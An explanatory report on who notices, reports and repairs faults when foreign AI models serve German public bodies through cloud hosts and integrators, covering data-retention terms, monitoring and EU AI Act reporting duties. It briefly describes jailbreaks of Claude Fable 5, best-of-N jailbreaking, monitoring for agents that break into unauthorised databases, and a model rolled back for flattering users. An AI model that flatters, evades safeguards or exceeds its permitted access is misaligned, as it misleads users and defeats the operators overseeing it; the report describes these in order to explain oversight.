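# Who detects, reports and fixes AI incidents when a model reaches a foreign government through intermediaries

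## How an AI model reaches a foreign government

Public bodies in many countries now use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, draft letters and summarise files. The company that trains a model is often in another country, and the public body may never deal with it directly. One firm runs the model, another builds it into a tool for caseworkers or citizens, and the public body has a contract with one of those two. An AI incident is an event in which such a system contributes to harm, as when wrong advice from a chatbot costs a citizen money. In this arrangement, the people who see the harm work in a different organisation from the people who can change the model, under different laws and perhaps in a different language. To get the fault fixed, reports of it have to reach the people who can change the model, and someone along the way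 needs the power to stop the service in the meantime.

### OpenAI for Germany

On 24 September 2025, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and the German business-software company SAP announced a service called OpenAI for Germany. According to OpenAI (2025), its models would reach the German public sector through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs on technology from Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Staff in governments, administrations and research institutions would use the models for tasks such as managing records and analysing administrative data. AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of steps in other software, would do some of this work. SAP planned to expand Delos Cloud's infrastructure in Germany to 4,000 GPUs, the processors that run AI models.

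SAP and OpenAI "announced the launch" of OpenAI for Germany, a service they intended to start in 2026, and SAP included the usual warning that forward-looking statements may turn out wrong. By early December 2026, no report had turned up that the service had started or been cancelled. It is safest to treat it as a published design that nobody has yet shown to be in operation.

The underlying platform, Delos Cloud, is further along. In July 2026 the outlet BTW Media reported, based on SAP's releases, that an operations centre near Gütersloh had opened in September 2025 and another near Leipzig in January 2026, when the data centres were still in "final preparation". Pilot customers include a federal employment institution and the state theatre in Stuttgart, which began testing Microsoft Office 365 and some Azure services in May. We can infer little from a test of office software about how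 an OpenAI model would behave on these German-run machines. SVA, the IT firm that helped the theatre, describes Delos Cloud as "currently being evaluated" by ministries and state administrations. Firms were still joining the partner programme in the autumn. Mittelstand Cafe's *BCC ist Delos-Cloud-Partner für sichere Migration und Governance* (2026) describes the offer of one such firm, BCC, to help with migration and governance.

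German offices have other routes to a model. In May 2026, the federal digital ministry awarded a contract worth up to €250 million for its own AI cloud, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Cloud und GovTech*. The ministry also has a project with SAP and the French developer Mistral, and in October it denied that it was pulling out, as heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (2026) reported. SAP is therefore part of at least two chains, each starting with a developer in a different country.

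### Four parties and four tasks

The developer is the company that trained the model, here OpenAI. The cloud host is a company other than the developer that runs the model for customers on its computers. The integrator builds the model into a service for a particular customer, and the deploying body is the public body that uses the finished service. Upstream means towards the developer, and downstream means towards the deploying body and the people its decisions affect. The home state is the developer's country, and the host state is the country where the service is used.

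Real companies don't fit neatly into these roles. Delos Cloud is the cloud host in the German plan, since it owns the infrastructure, runs the platform and licenses the products. But Microsoft supplies the technology, and staff of the IT company Arvato Systems work in the operations centres. SAP owns Delos Cloud and would also build applications on its platform, alongside partners such as SVA. BTW Media listed questions a customer should settle before relying on such an arrangement, including which team may delay or reject a Microsoft update, which declares an incident and which notifies customers. It found no exact escalation procedure in the public material.

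The four tasks in handling a fault are noticing that something is wrong, telling a person who can act on it, deciding how serious it is and whether the service should keep running, and fixing the cause.

Suppose a German city offers its residents an assistant built on an American model to answer questions about a heating allowance. The rules allow part-time students to claim the allowance, but the assistant says, in fluent and courteous German, that students cannot.

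A caseworker who knows the rules might spot this. A student who reads the answer and gives up never applies, so the city's files contain no trace of the harm. The developer may have a record of the conversation, depending on its logging and retention terms, but the record is of little use to someone who doesn't know the city's rules. Automated checks for forbidden use won't help much, because this use isn't forbidden. An advice charity that hears the same story from three students could easily be the first to notice, but it has no contract with anyone in the chain.

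Suppose the charity phones the city to report the problem. The city's IT desk has a support contract with the integrator and may never have spoken to the developer. The report must pass through at least one more company before it reaches anyone who can change the model, and each company along the way has to decide whether the problem is its own, someone else's or not a problem at all. Meanwhile, the city can switch the assistant off. It will weigh that against the queue of residents who would phone instead, without knowing whether other cities have the same problem. The integrator may know, if it sold them the same product.

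### One wrong answer, four possible causes

Who does the fixing depends on why the answer was wrong.

If the model had the correct rule but misread an exception, that is model misbehaviour. The developer is responsible for the lasting fix, although the integrator can often work around the problem with an extra instruction or a check on the output. If the integrator loaded last year's rulebook, the model's answer matched the rules it was given, and retraining it would not help. If the integrator built a tool for drafting letters that caseworkers would check, and the city gave the public access to it without those checks, the city is at fault and only the city can correct the problem. If an intruder altered the stored rules, the fix is up to whoever runs the breached system, which could be the cloud host, the integrator or the city.

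All four look identical to the student. To separate them, an investigator could give the model the current rulebook directly and ask the question again many times, since a language model's answers vary between runs. If the error persists, the model is the more likely cause. If it disappears, the investigator can check which documents the live service was using and who last changed them. The integrator has the documents and the instructions, the host has the access records, and the developer knows whether it altered the model last week. Nobody in the example has all of this information, so a wrong first guess about the cause can send the report to a company that has nothing to repair.

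The same example illustrates four terms. If a student loses the allowance, that is an incident. If a caseworker corrects the answer in time, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A flaw is any reproducible undesirable behaviour of a model, whether or not an attacker is involved, so a model that misreads the exception every time has a flaw even on days when no student asks. A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker can use, such as a badly protected upload page through which an outsider could replace the rulebook. An outdated rulebook can cause an incident even if the model has no flaw and the software has no vulnerability.

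### What the border adds

Most of this would also be true of a developer in Munich, but a foreign developer brings a second country's laws into play. Under the US Cloud Act, American authorities can demand data that American companies have in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. According to The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform*, this leaves it unclear how well the German service would protect government data. The outlet cited Anton Carniaux, a lawyer for Microsoft France, who told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the United States without French approval. He added that no such case had occurred. Carniaux was speaking of data that French public bodies send to Microsoft itself. Delos Cloud's answer is that a German company, under German jurisdiction, holds the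 data, which should weaken any claim that Microsoft controls it. It is unclear whether an American court would agree, and the Azure arrangement does not settle what data OpenAI itself might hold.

Secrecy rules, however, keep information from people who need it. Delos Cloud (2024) promised to meet the IT security and official secrecy requirements of the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. A useful fault report contains the prompt, the answer and the documents they were based on. In a benefits office, these may include a claimant's income and family circumstances, and in a ministry they may be classified. The city may therefore have to remove the details that would let an engineer in San Francisco reproduce the fault.

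Language is another difficulty. The wrong answer about the heating allowance is in German and concerns a German rule, and the error quite possibly depends on one word in a regulation. Someone upstream has to understand that word or trust the person downstream who does.

The home state can also cut off supply, as the United States did in June 2026. Anthropic, another American developer, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national, in the country or abroad, including its own non-citizen employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, 11:21 p.m. in Berlin. Anthropic had no reliable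 way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Three different organisations carried out the four tasks. Researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud, found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The US government learned of their report and decided to restrict the models. Anthropic then fixed the problem with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

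Observers disagreed about whether the order was proportionate. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same software weaknesses. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down, and Kahn relied on its account for those details. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, called the order "simply cartoonish", while the security researcher Peter Girnus thought a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to see it as one.

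The merits of the dispute hardly matter to a foreign public body. An office in Berlin that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight because of a cybersecurity question unrelated to its work, and no foreign government decided when it came back. Access also returned unevenly. American officials first cleared Mythos 5 for a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), and international partners were still waiting when the controls ended. Anthropic has since promised to notify government counterparts quickly of significant jailbreaks, but it did so in a list of commitments to the United States. SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, said in October that export controls and the European debate about sovereignty were shaping what clients require, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients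 Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026).

### Four forms of delivery

How severely such an order would affect the city with the heating allowance, and how soon a repair could reach it, depend on where the city's copy of the model runs. The table below shows the usual pattern, though contracts can change any entry.

| Form of delivery | Who can watch the model in use | Who puts a new version in place | If the home state cuts off supply |
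|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer, within its retention terms | The developer, for all customers | The service stops |
| Cloud host's copy | The host, and the developer where contracts allow | The developer and the host together | The service stops if the order binds either company |
| Isolated government installation | The local operator and the deploying body | The local operator, after its own checks | The installed copy may keep running, without updates |
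| Downloadable weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Existing copies keep running |

When an integrator uses the developer's own service, its software sends each question to the developer's computers and gets an answer. This form of access is the quickest to repair, but it is also the easiest to change without the customer's agreement, and a change that fixes one fault can introduce another. After Fable 5 returned with its stricter classifier, for example, a request that had worked in early June might go to an older model.

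Restoring a model takes an extra step when a cloud company hosts it. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible". Customers on those clouds had the same model with the same fault, but had to wait for one more company.

Delos Cloud comes close to an isolated installation. According to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, it is physically separate from Microsoft, the BSI monitors and controls the operating data that leaves it, and it can keep running without software updates in a crisis. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) also describes an agreement with Microsoft to keep services going if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe, and a pact with Bleu, a French counterpart, to help each other in a crisis. These measures are meant to keep services running,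 but the isolation that protects government data also prevents the developer from seeing faults, and a model running without updates doesn't get repairs. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how new versions of its models would enter Delos Cloud, or what information about their behaviour would leave it.

Developers have the least control over models whose weights can be downloaded. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer cannot see what such a copy does, recall it or correct it remotely. If the weights behind the city's assistant have a flaw, the integrator can retrain the model, add a check on the output or wait for the developer to publish a better version. If it waits, it has to learn that the new version exists, test it against the city's rules and install it. The developer may never know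 that the city was using its model.

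## What technical documents and contracts let each party see and change

Suppose a student complains that the city's assistant gave a wrong answer about the heating allowance, and an engineer asks to read the conversation. The developer, the cloud host, the integrator or the city may have a copy, or nobody may. Who has one depends on the cloud, the model and a data-retention setting, which the integrator may have chosen without asking the city. Cloud hosts publish their terms, and on Amazon's cloud the terms for the most capable Claude models changed twice in the summer of 2026.

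### Amazon Bedrock before and after June 2026

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers models from many developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. Before June 2026, prompts and outputs for every model on Bedrock stayed inside AWS's systems and the developers never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. That guarantee helped Bedrock pass many customers' procurement and legal reviews, but it also meant that developers learned of a wrong answer only if someone reported it to them.

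As of 9 June, customers could use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if they accepted a setting called "provider_data_share", which allowed their data to be kept for 30 days, shared with Anthropic and reviewed by humans. AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". A test in Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* showed that Fable 5 worked with no other setting.

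Anthropic retained conversations because some attacks don't show up in a single request. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless one request at a time. To limit the intrusion, Anthropic said its staff could not read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and a log they could not alter would record each access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

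Customers objected anyway. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, wrote that without its neutrality Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Anthropic would become a sub-processor, an additional company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf, so customers would need to amend contracts and review their legal basis for each use. Farris also thought the US Cloud Act would cover the retained data. InfoQ quoted a German practitioner who called the condition a "deal breaker". Another commenter had the legally required health-data agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic.

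Farris complained that AWS introduced the setting without notifying security teams, that one command changed it for a whole account, and that the change could appear in a different log from the one those teams' tools watched. In a government chain, the account probably belongs to the integrator. An engineer there could have changed who was allowed to read a ministry's prompts without anyone at the ministry finding out.

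The two companies also gave different accounts of where the data was. AWS said the data left AWS's boundary, while Anthropic said data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's systems and reviewers read the data where AWS stored it. A public body would want written confirmation of this, but Farris found that neither company had provided any.

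Anthropic had a good argument for keeping prompts long enough to compare them, but a weaker one for letting its own staff read them, since someone else could hold and review the data. The arrangement soon moved in that direction. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* describes switching an account from "provider_data_share" to a new setting, "aws_review", on 1 September, the day after Anthropic released the model. AWS's announcement of the model, reproduced in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, says that Amazon's staff carry out the human review and that customers need not share data with Anthropic. The change also applies to the original Fable 5. AWS's *Data retention* says the company doesn't currently share content with any model provider, even for customers who still have the old setting.

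| Bedrock setting | What AWS keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| none | Nothing | Nobody |
| default | Whatever the particular model requires | AWS's abuse checks; the developer does not receive it |
| aws_review | Prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, if the model requires review | AWS's systems and staff |
| provider_data_share | The same as aws_review, since AWS no longer shares data | The same as aws_review |

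The customer's setting only permits AWS to keep data, and whether AWS does so depends on the model. AWS keeps nothing that a customer sends to the older Claude Opus 4.8, even under the most permissive setting. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 run only if the customer allows review. If an integrator upgrades the city's assistant from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2, AWS therefore starts keeping residents' questions for 30 days. If the integrator lets AWS spread requests across regions, AWS stores each question in the region that processed it, which may be outside Germany.

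AWS's documents differ slightly on what its reviewers may open. The retention page allows review of any request to these models. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers Fable 5 and 5.1, automated systems analyse all retained traffic and people may look at what a classifier has flagged. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically.

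### Exemptions, and who gets the alert

Until 31 December 2026, AWS exempts customers eligible for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from all retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption, for example after misuse. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the programme as a retreat after pressure from enterprises, while Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presented it as a joint design with more than 100 customers, some in the public sector.

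The programme entered public beta in November. Customers store prompts and outputs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and automated systems search this data for patterns across many requests. An alert goes to the customer's security team as a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, so the automated search takes place outside Anthropic's systems.

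This addresses much of the privacy objection, but it also removes one way for the developer to learn about its own model. If an agent built on Claude breaks into a database it wasn't authorized to access, the alert goes to the customer. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's account mentions any duty for the customer to tell Anthropic what it finds. The customer in these documents is whoever holds the cloud account, which for the city's assistant is likely to be the integrator. The city would then depend on the integrator to pass the alert on.

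### Azure and Google

Microsoft itself monitors the use of OpenAI's models on Azure. As Microsoft described the process in July 2025, classifiers score prompts and outputs for harmful content, and other software looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model usually reviews what these systems flag, and an authorised Microsoft employee may read the text if the model's confidence is too low. For services deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who normally gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access.

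According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A (2025), Microsoft stores prompts and outputs for abuse checks for up to 30 days, and OpenAI has no access to them. Customers with very sensitive data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring". If Microsoft approves, it stops storing their prompts and outputs for these checks, and its staff no longer review them. Microsoft acknowledges that this may make detection less accurate.

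Finding out how to get zero data retention can be difficult. Lesson (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum, *How can I get a zero data retention agreement*, and one moderator replied that no public, self-service plan existed and recommended contacting an account manager. Another said that modified abuse monitoring was a way to get it, though usually only for customers with an enterprise agreement. The answers are compatible, but an official who read only the first could easily conclude that the option did not exist.

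What the developer can see also depends on the model, even within one cloud. Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its catalogue of models, but according to a forum post on Microsoft Learn that cites Microsoft's documentation, Anthropic manages the infrastructure Claude runs on there and processes the prompts and outputs. A city that knows only that its assistant runs "on Azure" therefore can't tell whether the developer processes its residents' questions.

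When Google Cloud logs prompts for abuse monitoring, it keeps them for up to 90 days in the region the customer selected. Its employees may assess flagged prompts and contact the customer, and Google may suspend a customer who fails to act. Customers can ask to opt out. In September 2025, Google Cloud logged prompts only for customers without an invoiced billing account, which would have left out many large organisations. This logging is off by default for other developers' models and open models.

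Fable 5 was again an exception. A July 2026 version of Google Cloud's terms required customers to share prompts and responses with Anthropic, and retained data stays in Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's page. Even with ordinary models, customers who want no data retained must take several separate steps, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

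### Copies that the developer cannot watch

On 2 December 2026, Amazon announced that customers could run Claude inside their own data centres, in installations it calls AI Factories. The customer supplies the building and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) says that model providers have no access to customers' content and that the system can keep AWS operators out while the model is answering. Government agencies in a national AI programme could share one installation.

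AWS can therefore maintain a machine whose conversations it can't read. If the heating assistant ran there, AWS would notice a failed processor or a slow reply, but not a wrong sentence about students. A fully isolated installation gives the upstream companies even less information.

Nobody upstream monitors a downloaded copy of a model, and cloud hosts can also monitor models with downloadable weights less closely than others. For example, AWS's special retention rule for OpenAI's models does not cover gpt-oss-120b or gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download.

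### Why abuse monitoring misses ordinary mistakes

Even a host that keeps every word for 30 days checks it only for narrow purposes. AWS looks for activity that breaks its own or a developer's terms of use. Microsoft looks for harmful content and for signs that a customer intends to abuse the service. The student's exchange with the assistant contains nothing that a classifier for weapons or cyberattacks would flag.

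Enterprise Frontier Safeguards goes somewhat further because it also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software vulnerability to get into an internal database. Catching this kind of misbehaviour by the model in a customer's ordinary work is an improvement. But the signs are technical, such as unauthorised access or stolen passwords, and a model that misreads an exception in a benefits regulation leaves none of them.

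The retention periods are also too short for this kind of error. The student may find out months later, from a friend who did get the allowance, and by then the host has probably deleted the conversation. Anthropic keeps its safety classifier results even for customers with a zero-retention agreement on its own platform, but a record that nothing looked dangerous can't help an engineer reproduce the mistake.

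The best evidence is likely to be in the integrator's logs, if it keeps any. One of the moderators who answered Lesson recommended keeping prompts and outputs out of application logs and discarding responses immediately after use. This is reasonable advice for protecting personal data, but a city that followed it might be unable to prove what its assistant told anyone. The city could instead keep a restricted log long enough to cover its appeal period and accept the privacy risk.

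The hosts' promises not to train on customers' data have a similar side effect. Amazon says that neither AWS nor the model providers use content from its on-premises service for training, so the wrong answer won't automatically lead to a correction in the next version of the model. Someone has to recognise the error, remove the personal details and send it upstream.

### Who can change the model or stop it

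The quickest fix is usually to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the integrator's software sends with each question. The integrator could add a sentence saying that part-time students qualify, test it and have it running the same day. No other customer would benefit, and the model would still misread the rule wherever the sentence was missing.

Several parties control filters. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, an integrator on Bedrock can add its own filters, which AWS calls Guardrails, and a separate AWS security service can warn it if, for example, a user logging in from a new location removes them. Anthropic, the developer, says its real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, including that of customers exempt from retention. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's safeguards sent prompts they classified as harmful in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry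 or health to Opus 4.8 instead. If they misclassified a legitimate question, a public health office that had tested Fable 5 could get an answer from a model it had not tested.

Only the developer can retrain the model that all its customers share. An integrator can sometimes fine-tune the model, which means training a custom version on more examples. Microsoft describes how Foundry does this with data that a customer uploads. Fine-tuning might fix the mistake about students, but the integrator would have to test the new version for other mistakes and repeat the work when it moved to a newer base model.

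An integrator can avoid unexpected changes by pinning a version, which means its software requests a particular release of the model instead of the newest one. Anthropic's November list shows Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all generally available, so a customer who had tested the June release could still use it five months later. Releases are eventually retired, though, and in 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. If a city needed three months to test a replacement and got only 60 days' notice, it would have to start testing before the notice arrived.

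A pinned model's behavior can still change, because pinning doesn't cover the developer's filters, such as the stricter classifier that came with Fable 5's return in July. A pinned version also keeps its flaws, so if Anthropic corrected the student error in Fable 5.2, the city would keep giving the wrong answer until the integrator moved it to the new version.

A developer can also return a model to an earlier version. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said it can rapidly roll back models worldwide and had done so after an update made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it could do the same within 12 hours and had tested the procedure in the previous year.

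Stopping the service takes less skill than repairing it, and more parties can do it. The city can take the assistant off its website, and the integrator can disconnect it. The developer can withdraw the model. InfoQ reported that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke every user's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the US government restricted the models in June. Cloud hosts can also cut off an individual customer, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it disabled services for an Israeli military unit.

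AWS may suspend a customer who breaks its terms or fails to answer its questions, which it sends to the email address on the account. If that address belongs to an employee who has left the integrator, the city could lose its assistant because nobody read a message. As an easy precaution, the city could ask the integrator who reads that mailbox.

### Reporting a fault, and what contracts promise

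These documents do not make clear who should receive a report about the student error. AWS takes responsibility for incidents in the Bedrock service and leaves customers to handle their own. That division works for a break-in or an outage. But if Bedrock is running normally and the integrator has set everything up correctly, and the model still misreads a rule, the fault lies with the model's developer, whom AWS's division leaves out.

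In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The companies may well have had internal procedures, and OpenAI described formal response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. But a city official cannot follow a procedure that only the developer's employees can read. The European Union's code of practice for developers now commits its signatories to open clear channels for downstream reports.

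Most of what these companies published was about hostile users. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly reported on fraudsters, hackers and influence campaigns that had tried to exploit their models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group to which a German benefits office does not belong, had agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though the institute found the details of this exchange unclear. Anthropic had also promised to tell a relevant US government body when a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones. Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" of certain serious risks, but did not specify in which country.

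The city therefore has to get most of its rights from its own contract. Anthropic's terms for its most capable models provide for notice of security breaches as set out in each customer's agreement, but a wrong answer about an allowance is not a security breach. The EU's voluntary model clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, are closer to what the city needs. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to build in automatic logging, correct a system that no longer meets the contract and inform the buyer.

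The supplier in such a contract is normally the integrator, which can promise only what it controls, such as keeping its own logs and telling the city when it changes the system prompt. It can't promise to report changes in the developer's classifier unless the developer or the host tells it about them. A useful contract would name the pinned version, set a retention period for logs, and require the integrator to forward every abuse alert and retirement notice within a fixed number of days. It would also require the integrator to pass the city's fault reports to the developer or host and tell the city how they responded.

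The table below lists what each party is usually allowed to do under published terms when a cloud host runs the model. What they do in practice can differ a good deal. For instance, AWS's terms allow it to review flagged conversations, but its documents don't show how often its staff do so, or whether they have ever told the developer about a fault in a model's ordinary answers.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
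|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usually no conversations on Bedrock; those it processes itself, as with Claude in Foundry, within its retention terms; reports that others send | The shared model, its safety classifiers and its retirement date; it can withdraw the model |
| Cloud host | Retained or flagged conversations, unless the customer has an exemption | Access to the model and the host's own filters; it can suspend a customer |
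| Integrator | Its own logs, abuse alerts and emails to the account holder | The system prompt, stored documents, added filters, pinned version and any fine-tuned copy; it can disconnect the service |
| Deploying body | Complaints, case files and any logs its contract entitles it to | Staff checks and the uses it permits; it can take the service offline |
| Person affected | Their own conversation and the decision that followed | Nothing in the system; they can complain or appeal |

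## Who must report to whom under European Union law

European Union law might require someone to report a fault even if the city's contract doesn't. The AI Act of 2024 gives reporting duties to the deploying body, the integrator and the developer, but some of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before much of the Act was due to apply.

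### Providers and deployers

The Act places most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers of models, while the integrator is usually the provider of the heating assistant. The city is the deployer because it uses the assistant under its own authority.

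A city can also become a provider without meaning to. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the definition of a provider includes public authorities. If a city commissions an assistant and launches it under its own name, the city could be the provider and the integrator its supplier. Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A city might do this by giving the public access to a letter-drafting tool meant for caseworkers. The city, rather than the integrator, would then have to report to the regulator.

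The Act's duties for importers and distributors may not cover cloud hosts, because it defines both roles by their dealings in AI systems, and a host may supply only access to a model. Amazon or Microsoft would more likely count as a third party supplying a service to the integrator, with duties that depend largely on its written agreement with the integrator.

### From the city to the regulator

The reporting duties of deployers and integrators cover only high-risk systems, which are mostly systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act or safety components of regulated products. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that uses a resident's income and circumstances to state whether they qualify probably falls under Annex III. An assistant that only explains the published rules may not, and in that case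 neither the city nor the integrator would have to report its mistakes under these articles, even if it misled many students.

Article 26(5) requires the city to monitor a high-risk system. If the city has reason to think that normal use may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the system and tell both the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) and either the provider or the distributor. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority.

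The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the city takes over the provider's duty to report.

Under Article 73, the integrator must report a serious incident to the authority in the member state where it occurred. It must do so as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The integrator can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

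After reporting an incident, the integrator must investigate it and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft mentions software updates and configuration changes to the components involved. The integrator might therefore have to notify the regulator before making a repair as small as adding a sentence to the system prompt, and it would be wise to save the old prompt.

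The Omnibus changes which regulator receives some reports. If one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system, the provider generally reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. If the city bought a ready-made assistant from OpenAI, the report would go to the AI Office, but if SAP built the assistant on OpenAI's model, it would go to a German authority. National regulators remain responsible for some systems regardless of who developed the model, including systems for critical infrastructure and those that law enforcement authorities provide. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* advises providers to adapt their procedures to the change in regulator.

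This could send information to the wrong country. The AI Office must forward the information to the authority where the provider or its legal representative is located. If an American developer had its representative in Dublin, that would be the Irish authority, even if every affected student lived in Germany. German regulators would still supervise the city as deployer and should hear from it directly, if the city had recognised the incident.

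### The developer's report and the Code of Practice

Developers have a separate duty under Article 55(1)(c), which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities needed to fall into this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

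The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for developers that sign it, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and mostly match those for integrators.

| Type of harm | Integrator's report under Article 73 | Developer's first report under the Code |
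|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement that is also a serious incident | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

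The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. A developer that hasn't signed the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate Commission template for these reports, and notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

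Foreign developers must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the technical documentation for 10 years, answers the AI Office's requests and cooperates with regulators, including when a company has built the model into another product. A representative that believes the developer is breaking its obligations must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This gives European regulators someone to contact within their jurisdiction. The required mandate doesn't cover fault reports from customers, so the representative doesn't have to handle the city's.

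### Which duties apply in December 2026

The amended dates put the reporting chain in a strange order.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of a model's capabilities and limits, Article 53 | Developer to integrator | 2 August 2025 |
| Serious incidents with systemic-risk models, Article 55 | Developer to AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| Serious incidents with high-risk systems, Article 73 | Integrator to national authority, or to the AI Office in some cases | 2 August 2026 on paper |
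| Supply agreement, Article 25 | Integrator and developer to each other | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice of a serious incident, Article 26 | City to integrator, then to others | 2 December 2027 |

The last two dates apply to Annex III systems, and the equivalent date for regulated products is 2 August 2028. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, does not get this extension. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

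Article 73 probably has no practical effect on the heating assistant yet, although the dates, taken literally, mean that the integrator had to start reporting incidents 16 months before the city has to tell it about any. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Article 111(2) also limits the Act's effect. For high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date, which include every benefits assistant now in use, the Act applies only if their design changes significantly from that date on.

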